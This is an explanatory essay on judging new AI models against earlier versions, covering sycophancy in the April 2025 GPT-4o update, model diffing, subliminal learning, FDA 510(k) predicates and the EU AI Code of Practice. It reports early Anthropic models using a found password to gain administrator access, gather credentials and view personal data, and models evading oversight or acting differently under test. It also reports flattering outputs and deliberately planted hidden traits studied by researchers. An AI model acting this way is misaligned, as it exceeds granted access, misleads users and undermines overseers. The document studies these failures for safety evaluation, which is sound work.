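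Anthropic's account of the incidents has changed. thezvi relates a critic's complaint that the company told Congress they were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from this. The 31 August statement, which names both a security failure and two alignment problems, is more convincing because the misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems but not everything they did there.

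The company gave further details on 26 October, when it filed documents for its planned public share sale. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that the sessions involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one, an early model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic told investors it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their tasks or trying to evade oversight. It also warned that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehavior, and that more capable models have become better at getting around oversight. If that continues, a clean record for the next model will be weaker evidence than the same record was for Sonnet 3.7.

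## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the search for differences between versions

Anthropic's risk reports rely partly on what people noticed while they used earlier Claude models. An April 2025 failure at OpenAI shows why such experience matters. An update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, did well in the company's tests, including a trial with users. OpenAI saw within three days of the release that the updated model flattered people, and withdrew it.

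OpenAI published two accounts of the update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared on 29 April 2025 and admits that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* followed on 2 May and explains the training and the tests in more detail.

### What OpenAI changed and what it measured

To update GPT-4o, OpenAI first trains a model on good responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, with several reward signals scoring the model's responses. The signals cover such things as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users, so their relative weights shape the model's behavior.

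The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and incorporated fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results were generally good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI uses thumbs-up ratings as one measure in such tests, and this favored the update because it had partly learned to earn approval.

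Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery, which nobody explicitly flagged. OpenAI decided that users' positive reactions outweighed these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. He has a point, but a company that stopped every release that felt slightly off would release very little. OpenAI needed a test that could confirm or dismiss the testers' concerns, but none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy.

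OpenAI's written standard for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy, but nobody had turned that part of the text into a check that a new version had to pass. A comparison between two versions covers only the qualities someone has chosen to measure, and this one left out sycophancy.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. The new version not only complimented people but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which OpenAI regarded as a possible danger to mental health. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

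### How much flattery remained

OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced than the one it had just withdrawn, which leaves open how much the restored version flattered people. Suppose, hypothetically, that the restored version praised a bad business plan 20 times out of 100 and the April version 60 times. Going back would prevent 40 cases of flattery but would leave the other 20.

Neither post gives a sycophancy score for either version. OpenAI does mention that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while before the update, so the restored version may have been sycophantic too. The avoidance of unwelcome honesty that Wang and colleagues found in 2026 and OpenAI's later update to make GPT-6 less flattering suggest that the problem was not limited to one update, though neither measures the GPT-4o version of early April 2025.

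OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and treat behavior problems as grounds for stopping a release. A sycophancy test with a fixed standard scores each version separately, so it can show that the old version is sycophantic too.

### Counting errors with and without the right answers

A simple example shows how much a comparison gains from correct answers. An old and a new model each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The old model gets 900 right and the new one 920. The new model corrects 60 of the old one's mistakes and makes 40 mistakes that the old one didn't make:

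| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 860 | 40 |
| Old model wrong | 60 | 40 |

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. The negative flip rate (NFR) is the share of such cases among all cases:

NFR = (old model right and new model wrong) / (all cases) = 40 / 1,000 = 4 percent

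The accuracy figures, 90 and 92 percent, show a two-point gain but not these 40 cases. People who relied on the old answers will notice the cases, and any software built around those answers will be affected.

Negative flips are common even when nothing seems to have changed. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that had the same design and differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. Both labeled 78.3 percent of the test images correctly, but they differed on 10.4 percent of the images. If the flips went equally in both directions, replacing one classifier with the other would produce negative flips on 5.2 percent of the images.

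A developer can reduce the negative flip rate to zero by copying the old model, but the copy keeps all the old mistakes. Distillation, which trains a new model to imitate an old one, has a milder form of this defect because the new model also learns to imitate the mistakes. Yan and colleagues therefore gave extra weight to imitation on the images that the old model had labeled correctly. In one experiment, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44 to 2.35 percent, while the new model's error rate hardly changed (30.29 percent without the method and 30.47 percent with it). The method requires correct labels, because without them the developer can't tell which of the old answers to imitate.

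Without the correct answers to the 1,000 questions, we know only that the models answer 100 of them differently. Even if we also know that the old model got 900 right, we can't tell whether the new one is better. It could have gotten anywhere from 800 right, if all 100 differences are new mistakes, to 1,000, if they are all corrections.

The evaluator could look up the correct answers to just those 100 questions and find the 60 corrections, the 40 negative flips and the exact gain of 20 questions, with a tenth of the work of checking every question. But the 40 mistakes that both models make are among the 900 questions on which they agree. To find any of them, the evaluator has to check some of those questions too. A random sample of 100 of the 900 would contain four or five shared mistakes on average, enough to show that the models can agree on a wrong answer.

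When a question has more than two possible answers, comparing two models catches some cases where both are wrong. The comparison flags the question if one model names Sydney as the capital of Australia and the other names Melbourne, but not if both name Sydney.

When testers don't have the correct answers, they can sometimes check how a model's answers relate to each other instead. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) used ten rules of this kind, called metamorphic relations, to compare four versions of a text classifier across three updates. It found 16 regressions and rated 11 serious enough to block a release, although common updates could leave overall performance intact. A rule for flattery might require a model to judge an essay the same way whether or not the user claims to have written it. Testers can check each version against that rule separately, so they could find a fault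 that both versions share.

Researchers now also count negative flips when they update language models or train them on people's preferences, according to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026). Training on preferences is the kind of change that went wrong in April 2025. But to count negative flips for flattery, someone must first decide which responses are wrong. They could, for example, give the model business plans with known flaws and mark as wrong any response that doesn't mention them.

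### Searching for changes in the outputs

OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy because it already knew about the risk. An update may also cause changes that nobody has thought of. Model diffing searches for these by comparing the behavior or internal features of two models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, liken it to software that shows programmers which lines of code have changed, so that they don't have to reread the whole program.

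The simplest method compares outputs. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. A third language model described how each pair of responses differed. The researchers grouped similar descriptions and had a language model summarize each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A uses more tables". A language model then tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. It recorded how often the behavior appeared (the frequency) and, when it did, how often the hypothesis named the right model (the accuracy).

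They tried a second method, which compares the internal features that a separate model uses when it reads the two sets of responses. Both methods found undocumented changes between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Simpler counts confirmed these changes. The share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 percent, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2 to 11.1 percent.

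In another comparison, one model had received extra training on risky financial advice, which made it give harmful advice more generally. The hypothesis about harmful advice had an accuracy of 100 percent but a frequency of only 3.4 percent, or 17 of the 500 prompts. A tester who read a few dozen responses might easily have missed the harmful advice.

The third comparison failed. The researchers used a model that another group had trained to assume, without saying so, that the user was female. Neither method found this, though both reported shorter and poorer responses, which were real side effects of the training. Kempf and colleagues checked afterward and found that the model had never stated its assumption on these prompts, few of which gave it a reason to, so diffing the outputs could not reveal it.

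A wider set of reference models can help a little. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a procedure in which a language model compares one model's response with several other models' responses to the same prompt and lists the properties that only the first response has. If the other models come from different developers, this may expose a habit that runs through all of one developer's versions, but it won't expose one that the whole industry shares.

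Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could have flagged the GPT-4o update before release. It probably would have detected something, because the change was large and affected ordinary conversations. But some of OpenAI's testers had already noticed a change in tone. A diff might have shown them more exactly what had changed, for instance that the new version praised users more often. Someone would still have had to decide that this was bad, even though users in an A/B test had liked the new version.

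### Searching for changes inside the models

Examining a model's internals may reveal changes that rarely affect its outputs. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A program called a sparse autoencoder approximates each list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognize, such as apologies or elections.

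A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two or more models at once. As *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains, each feature has a single strength for a given piece of text but a separate direction in each model, and that direction describes what the feature contributes to the model's activations. If d_A and d_B are a feature's directions in models A and B, and ‖d‖ is the length of a direction, then A's share of the feature is

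R_A = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

A value near 1 means the feature belongs almost entirely to A, a value near 0 means it belongs to B, and a value near 0.5 means the models share it.

Crosscoders learn by reconstructing both models' activations. A shared feature helps with both reconstructions, so the method tends to find what the models have in common, while an auditor is looking for differences. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved parts of the dictionary for features that could help reconstruct only one model's activations. They trained this version on 100 million pairs of activations from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B.

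One of the features exclusive to Qwen was for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. When the researchers strengthened it, Qwen answered a question about Tiananmen Square with propaganda instead of its usual refusal. When they suppressed it, the answer became more truthful. A Llama feature produced claims of American superiority. The researchers had expected to find political features, but when they compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with a DeepSeek model, they also found an unexpected feature that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made gpt-oss-20b refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

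Altering a feature and watching the output is an important check because a model's activations can contain information that the model never uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives this warning about a related technique. Most of the supposedly exclusive features reflected no meaningful difference in behavior. The results also depended on chance and on the researchers' settings. The party feature appeared in every training run, but the American superiority feature appeared in only four out of five. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend the method as a first screen, followed by other tests.

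Their version had trouble comparing a model with a slightly retrained copy of itself, which is closer to what happens in a routine update. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, addressed this by training the crosscoder to predict the difference between the two models' activations as well as the activations themselves. If a is the original model's activation and b the retrained model's, the added penalty is

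‖(b − a) − (W_b − W_a)z‖²

where z holds the strengths of the features and W_a and W_b hold their directions in the two models. Only the features not reserved for shared content may help with this prediction. Otherwise the shared features could absorb the small changes that the auditor is looking for.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models with known alterations, such as false beliefs or a word the model had to keep secret. In each model, they found features that changed the trained behavior when strengthened or suppressed. The method did better than earlier crosscoders and about as well as some simpler techniques that don't use a dictionary. But the alterations were all narrow and deliberate, and the models had at most nine billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to a major update of a much larger model.

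### Faults that produce no difference

According to *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), three successive Claude models, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, left out the existing test functions when they worked on Rust code. Opus 4.6 kept all 28 of them. A regression oracle that compared each model with its predecessor would have missed the fault for two updates and then flagged the correction, which are the two characteristic errors of such oracles. It would have worked well on the smaller Haiku models. Haiku 3 preserved all the tests written into the documentation of Python code, Haiku 3.5 removed every one, and Haiku 4.5 preserved them again.

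Looking inside the models doesn't remove this limit. In another experiment, Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction in Llama's activations that makes the model sycophantic and translated it into a direction in Qwen, using only features that the crosscoder had classed as shared. Qwen then flattered people in much the same way. Evidently both models can express flattery through shared features, so an auditor who reads only the lists of exclusive features would never find it there.

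An auditor can also study the features the two models share, but the dictionary for this pair had 131,072 features. Without a difference to narrow the search, the auditor has to know what to look for, which requires a prior view of which behavior is bad.

### Traits inherited from another model

Shared faults are more common because developers don't build each version independently. OpenAI, for example, mentions responses written by existing models in its account of its training. If an old model flatters people in those responses, a new model trained on them can learn to flatter too. Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that filtering out every flattering response may not be enough to prevent this.

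Alex Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The experimenter instructs a teacher model to love cats, for example, and asks it to continue sequences of random numbers. A filter removes any reply that contains anything except numbers. The experimenter then trains a student model on the remaining sequences without showing it the instruction. In some cases, the student names cats as its favorite animal much more often than it did before training.

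The teacher and the student must start from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) credits Zur and colleagues with one explanation, that words and numbers can become entangled inside a model. Making "owl" more likely may also make "087" more likely, and vice versa. A student built on the same base would have the same entanglements, so learning the teacher's numbers could also make "owl" more likely. In another study it cites, the effect mostly disappeared when the researchers excluded from training the rare positions where teachers with different traits would have chosen different numbers.

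A student may inherit only part of its teacher's trait. Amjith and colleagues trained some students on numbers from a teacher that loved cats and others on numbers from one that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, the first group named a cat in 42 percent of answers and the second in 39 percent, compared with 8 percent for the original model. The students apparently picked up the subject of cats but not the teacher's opinion of them. The result varied with the trait, and students of a teacher that hated the color crimson rarely chose it as their favorite.

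The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only when they used LoRA, a common and inexpensive technique that trains a small add-on to the model, and only when the add-on was of intermediate size. The effect disappeared when they retrained the whole model. In one case the share of answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9 to 50.4 percent, but it was only 12.9 percent when they left out the system prompt that the student had seen in training. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that students based on Llama 3 barely changed. Its method could still approximately reconstruct the teacher's instruction from the numbers, so the trait leaves a trace in the data whether or not a student picks it up.

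These results suggest that hidden inheritance is a minor risk for a developer who retrains a whole model. They don't rule it out, because Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and related models using OpenAI's training service, and OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works. Openly flattering responses can also pass on flattery directly, without a hidden channel.

Whether a diff can reveal an inherited trait depends on the reference version. Kassem and colleagues compared a student that had learned a preference for cats from numbers with the model it had started from, and found a feature that responded to cats and to numbers in games. Amjith and colleagues identified the traits of nearly all their students by examining only what the training had changed in each model's weights. Both studies used the model from before the training as the reference. Comparing the student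 with its cat-loving teacher could easily have missed the preference, because both favored cats. A developer who trains a new model on its predecessor's responses has the same problem if the predecessor is the only reference. Adding an older model that was not trained on those responses could expose the inherited habit, unless the older model has it too.

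## Clearing medical devices by comparison with earlier devices

AI developers choose to compare a new model with its predecessor, but for most medical devices in the United States, the law requires such a comparison. Under the 510(k) procedure, a company may sell a new device if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds it "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. According to Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, 98 percent of reviewed devices take this route. The procedure dates from 1976, so there are decades of evidence about what happened to products after a regulator accepted them for their similarity to older ones.

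### How the first predicates entered

Before 1976 the FDA had no power to stop a new device from going on sale. Congress changed this after several scandals, including one over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive that caused serious infections and some deaths. The new law sorted devices by risk, from Class I (toothbrushes) through Class II (infusion pumps) to Class III (pacemakers). Before selling a new Class III device, a manufacturer was supposed to obtain premarket approval, which requires reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

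Many devices were already in use, however, and Congress could not take them all away from patients while the FDA reviewed them. As the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996) explains, the law let these devices stay on the market without review. To keep their makers from having a monopoly, it also let competitors sell substantially equivalent devices. For high-risk devices this was meant to be temporary, but the FDA couldn't keep up. By 1983, nearly 1,000 of the roughly 1,100 Class III devices introduced since 1976 had entered the market as equivalents. Companies preferred this route, probably because it involved much less review. According to figures from 1987, the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on a premarket approval and 20 on a 510(k) clearance.

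Once the FDA has cleared a device, the next manufacturer can use it as a predicate. As in a proof by induction, all the devices are safe if the first is safe and each later one is at least as safe as the one before, but nobody had established that the first device was safe.

### The legal test

The FDA's guidance *The 510(k) Program* presents the decision as a flowchart, which DiMe's *510(k) Decision Making Flowchart* reproduces. In simplified form, the reviewer asks:

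1. Is the predicate legally on the market? If not, the manufacturer needs another one.
2. Do the two devices have the same intended use? If not, they aren't equivalent.
3. Do they have the same technological characteristics, such as design, materials and energy source? If so, they are equivalent.
4. If the characteristics differ, do the differences raise different questions of safety or effectiveness? If so, the devices aren't equivalent.
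5. If they don't, are the methods for studying the differences acceptable, and do the data demonstrate equivalence? If both answers are yes, the FDA clears the device.

This is more demanding than a regression oracle that checks whether two outputs match. Reviewers use medical and engineering knowledge to decide which differences matter, and they can ask for laboratory, animal or clinical data. But they judge the new device against the predicate, and they don't assess at any step whether the predicate is good enough. A faithful copy of a dangerous device can pass at step 3, while a safer device with an unfamiliar design may fail at step 4, and its maker then needs another route to market. The stored delivery-fee test can produce the same two errors.

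*Lohr* concerned a pacemaker lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart. In 1982, the FDA found Medtronic's lead substantially equivalent to older ones. Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defective lead was the likely cause, and Lohr sued. Medtronic argued that the FDA's finding amounted to a federal design requirement, which would block a claim of negligent design under state law.

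The Supreme Court disagreed. Quoting the lower court, it wrote that the process "is focused on equivalence, not safety", and noted that the FDA had never formally reviewed the lead's design for safety under the 1976 law. The FDA had also warned Medtronic in its 1982 letter that the finding did not denote official approval and that advertising it as approval would break the law.

Some lawyers think *Lohr* no longer describes the procedure. vLex's *Can What The Supreme Court Said About Device Clearance In Lohr* argues that the case dealt with a temporary arrangement for devices equivalent to those of 1976. A commentary on Mondaq adds that Congress has made the FDA responsible for providing reasonable assurance of safety, and cites the argument that the 1990 amendments strengthened the clearance requirements. This is a fair objection to using a 1982 review as evidence of how reviewers work today,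 but it does little to answer concerns about a modern device whose chain of predicates runs back through reviews from that period.

### Two family trees

The FDA cleared the DePuy ASR XL, an artificial hip in which metal moves against metal, in July 2008 without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) uses FDA documents to trace the hip's chain of predecessors back more than five decades, through 95 devices, to three metal hips from before 1976. According to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), all three had gone out of use long before 2008 because patients who received them needed repeat surgery much more often than patients with other hips.

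In 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13 percent of patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy had withdrawn the device in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and recalled it worldwide in 2010.

The ASR XL may have failed because of an inherited fault, but it also differed from each of its predecessors. Its surface, metal-on-metal joint and large head each resembled a feature of some predicate, but no predicate had combined all three. Ardaugh and colleagues call this a "split predicate". The device's ancestry can't establish whether the old design or the new combination caused the failures. A clinical trial might have revealed the problem in either case, since the excess of repeat operations was visible in Australian data after nine months. Ardaugh and colleagues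 chose this hip because it had failed, so its history doesn't show how often such chains of predicates lead to a faulty device.

In *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse*, Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues (2017) traced clearances forward from two products, the Mersilene Mesh (cleared in 1985) and the ProteGen Sling (cleared in 1996). Surgeons implant transvaginal mesh to support pelvic organs that have dropped out of place. The researchers searched FDA databases for later devices that relied on the two products and found 61, with no clinical trial evidence in any of the submissions. For mesh products later tested in randomized trials, the first trial appeared a median of five years after clearance, and in one case 14 years after.

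Surgeons had used Mersilene for hernias since 1954, but *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* notes that nobody had tested it in the pelvic floor.

In 2012, after reports of serious complications, the FDA ordered manufacturers to study their mesh devices. Of 119 orders, 79 ended with the manufacturer taking the device off the market and 26 with a change in its stated use, so that the order no longer applied. Eleven led to seven studies, none of which had reported results by March 2017. The FDA moved the mesh to Class III in 2016. In April 2019, BMJ reports, the FDA ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling mesh for this use because they couldn't show that it worked better than repair with the patient's own tissue or was comparably safe. Comparing mesh with surgery that uses no mesh can reveal a fault that all meshes share.

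Heneghan was an expert witness in a medical device case at the time, though others can check his team's counts against public records. The tree includes a tape for treating urinary incontinence, and the researchers cite evidence that slings of this general type are safe and effective. Descent from a poor device is therefore a reason to test a new one, but it doesn't prove that the new one is bad.

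### Drift along the chain

*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. The median mesh cited one predicate but had 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one mesh had 165 ancestors.

Small changes can add up over that many generations. If a test accepts any difference up to δ between a device and its predicate, then after n generations the newest device can differ from the first by as much as nδ. For example, if reviewers treat a 3 percent loss of strength as insignificant, seven such losses would leave 0.97⁷, or about 81 percent, of the original strength. A regression test that requires identical output doesn't have this problem, because if each version matches the one before it, the newest also matches the first.

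Officially there should be no decline, because each device must be at least as safe and effective as its predicate. Decline can still happen because reviewers can overlook a small deterioration or consider it harmless, and a laboratory test may not measure the property that matters inside a patient. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, describes critics' concern that loose definitions of "intended use" have let substantially altered and even novel devices through as equivalents. Comparing each new device with a fixed early reference, as well as with its immediate predicate, would reveal the drift, but not whether the change was for better or worse.

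Another weakness is that withdrawing a predicate from the market doesn't cancel the clearance of later devices based on it, and often doesn't prevent new clearances. The FDA relied on the ProteGen Sling in clearing later meshes, and *Global Convergence on the Bioethics of Surgical Implants* lists the sling among meshes withdrawn after rising complication rates. Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the FDA's device center, said in 2012 that the center had to accept an eligible predicate unless the agency or a court had ordered the older device off the market. A device that its maker recalls voluntarily therefore remains available as a predicate.

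When a device is recalled because of its design, someone needs to look at the later devices whose clearance depended on that design. Automatically removing every descendant of a recalled device would go too far, since a recall may concern a bad batch or a misprinted label rather than the design.

### Recalls as a measure of safety

Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, studied 156 cleared devices that were subject to Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. (Class I is the most serious class of recall, the reverse of the order used for device classes.) Of the 127 devices whose predicates they could identify, 56 (44.1 percent) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. They also found that devices descended from recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a Class I recall (95 percent confidence interval,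 3.59 to 11.40).

The 44.1 percent describes devices that had already failed. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* cites a much lower figure for cleared devices in general, 4.3 percent of which relied on a predicate with an ongoing recall. The risk ratio is more informative, but it doesn't prove that faults pass from predicate to descendant. Some kinds of device are more dangerous than others, and some companies may make worse products or report problems more readily. Matching reduces these differences but may not remove them.

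A second study from the same month, *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, had partly similar results. According to MedTech Dive, the study found that devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81.2 percent more likely than average to be recalled. But devices with older predicates had fewer recalls, and McCarty (2023), in *JAMA article says three recalls for predicate devices drives recalls*, notes that technological differences from the predicate had no discernible association with recalls. This evidence supports concern about inherited faults more than concern about drift, although a study of single steps can't rule out problems that build up over seven steps.

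Most cleared devices are never recalled. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, found recalls for 197 of 3,194 cleared devices (6.2 percent), and only 11 of these were Class I. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, reviewed 28,556 devices across medicine. Nearly all devices come through 510(k), and so had 97 percent of the recalled ones. Devices with full premarket approval had 2.7 times the hazard of recall of 510(k) devices.

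This doesn't mean that full review makes devices less safe. The two groups aren't comparable, because the FDA reserves full review mainly for devices that can do the most harm. A device can also be unsafe without being recalled. Most of the mesh makers that received study orders stopped selling the device, and such withdrawals may not be counted as recalls. The FDA lists even the 2011 ASR XL recall as Class II, so a study restricted to Class I recalls would leave out the system's best-known failure.

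### The case for keeping the procedure

Fully reviewing every device would take far more reviewer time. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* cites a government count of 13,199 submissions for Class I and II devices under 510(k) from 2003 to 2007. At the old averages of 1,200 hours for a full review and 20 for a 510(k) review, fully reviewing them all would have taken about 15.6 million extra hours, or some 1,700 additional reviewers working for five years. This estimate is rough, because the averages are dated and many of the devices were simple. Patients would also have waited longer for useful products, and small companies might not have survived the delay.

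Full review does not catch everything either. RAPS describes a study by Mooghali and colleagues of 193 high-risk devices that had premarket approval. Most features of the devices and their studies had no significant association with later recalls, and the researchers concluded that monitoring after release is essential. The strongest defense of 510(k) is therefore that it reserves costly full review for the devices that need it. The hips and the mesh seriously weaken this defense because they needed full review but were cleared without it.

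### The 2011 verdict and the reforms since

In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, reviewed the procedure at the FDA's request. It concluded that 510(k) could not become a real evaluation of safety and effectiveness as long as the standard was equivalence to an earlier device, and recommended designing a new system instead of modifying the old one. It did not claim that cleared devices were generally unsafe. The FDA was open to improvements but replied that the procedure should stay.

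The FDA has improved the procedure gradually. In December 2011 the FDA (2011) issued a draft that merged and updated guidance from 1986 and 1998. According to FDAnews' *FDA Devises Flow Chart to Guide 510(k) Evaluations*, this suggested that the procedure would survive. The final version followed in 2014. Citeline's *A No-Predicate 510(k) Future* describes a later plan for an optional route that avoids direct comparison with a predicate. The FDA introduced this route in 2019 for certain well-understood types of device, whose makers can meet published performance criteria instead. These criteria are closer to a specification, but the FDA sets them with reference to devices already on the market.

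In September 2023 the FDA published three more draft guidances, described in *CDRH's New Draft Guidances to Continue to Modernize the 510(k) Program* (2023). One of them, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device*, recommends choosing a predicate without a design-related recall. It directly addresses the problem of withdrawn predicates, but it isn't binding, and in February 2026 the FDA still listed it as "under construction". Joseph Ross, one of Kadakia's co-authors, told Medical Xpress (2023) that closing the loophole would take an act of Congress.

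The FDA's attention has since moved toward software. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency's priorities for the coming year include final guidance on devices that use AI. Nearly all such devices reach the market through 510(k), and Radiology Business' *AI-enabled devices lacking validation data prior to FDA clearance* reports that those without prospective validation, meaning tests on new patients planned in advance, are more likely to be recalled. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) proposed assessing the competence of generative AI devices roughly as medicine assesses doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical conditions. These tests would examine what a device can do, not just how closely it resembles an older one. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) adds that the agency is considering whether to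 accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterward.

### Lessons for other products

The logical weaknesses of 510(k) apply to any rule that accepts a product because it resembles an accepted one, including the European provision for AI models that are "similarly safe or safer". The new product can inherit the earlier one's faults, small differences can add up over a chain of comparisons, and the earlier product may be withdrawn.

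The recall rates reflect how implants wear, how surgeons use them and how readily companies report trouble, so a 6 percent recall rate for plastic surgery devices is no basis for predicting how many language models will fail. The consequences of a mistake also differ. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, while a patient with a faulty hip implant needs another operation. On the other hand, some language models behave differently when they are being tested, which hip implants don't do.

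Researchers could trace the hips and the mesh back to earlier devices only because the FDA publishes its clearances and usually the predicates behind them. Heneghan and colleagues could not do the same for Europe, where the approval files were closed. Finding the descendants of a faulty AI model will require a similar public record of the reference model used for each new model.

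## The European rule on "similarly safe or safer" AI models

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also lets a company skip parts of the safety review for a new AI model if it is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. This comparison has less effect than the one used for American medical devices, because it removes certain duties but doesn't by itself clear a model for sale.

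According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Code appeared on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which arise from the most advanced capabilities and could significantly affect the EU market. It currently presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Act does not specify how to assess these risks, and the Code's Safety and Security chapter sets out one way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI have signed the Code, while xAI has signed only this chapter.

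A signatory can expect the European Commission to check mainly whether it follows the Code, while other companies have to demonstrate compliance some other way. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, calls this benefit a "presumption of conformity". That term may be too strong, because the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. An exemption in the Code therefore doesn't cancel any duty under the Act.

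### Which models can serve as a reference

The exemptions depend on comparing the new model with a "safe reference model". The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the text, gives three conditions for a reference, in substance as follows:

- The model was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has completed the full risk process with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its report.
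- The provider knows enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

A model qualifies for this status separately for each systemic risk, so it might be a safe reference for cyberattacks but not for manipulation. Every provider has to consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The comparison is also between specific versions of the models, so the safety of a version with strict filters doesn't establish the safety of one without them.

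In the full process, the provider identifies the risks and develops scenarios in which they could occur. It then tests the model, estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, and compares these estimates with limits it set in advance. If the risks are too high, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. The provider sends the results in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Providers choose their own limits, as CSET points out, but they have to justify them and can't relax them just before a release. A reference model that has completed this process has its own safety evidence, which the first medical predicates lacked.

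A model that was on the market before 10 July 2025 needs no such evidence. The drafters had a practical reason to include these models, since none could have completed a process the chapter had only just defined. But excluding them would only have required the first new models to go through the whole review. Admitting them by date accepts their existing behavior, including any faults nobody has noticed, unless somebody has grounds to object.

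The number of such models is limited. At the time of the third draft, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, cited an Epoch AI analysis that put the number of models under the systemic-risk rules at around 25. No later model can qualify by date. A new model can't be clearly more capable than its reference model, so these reference models are of little use to providers of today's strongest models. Providers will probably use them mainly for smaller and cheaper models.

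However, the European Commission gives models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. In the meantime, a provider can obtain exemptions for a new model by comparing it with an old one that doesn't yet have to comply.

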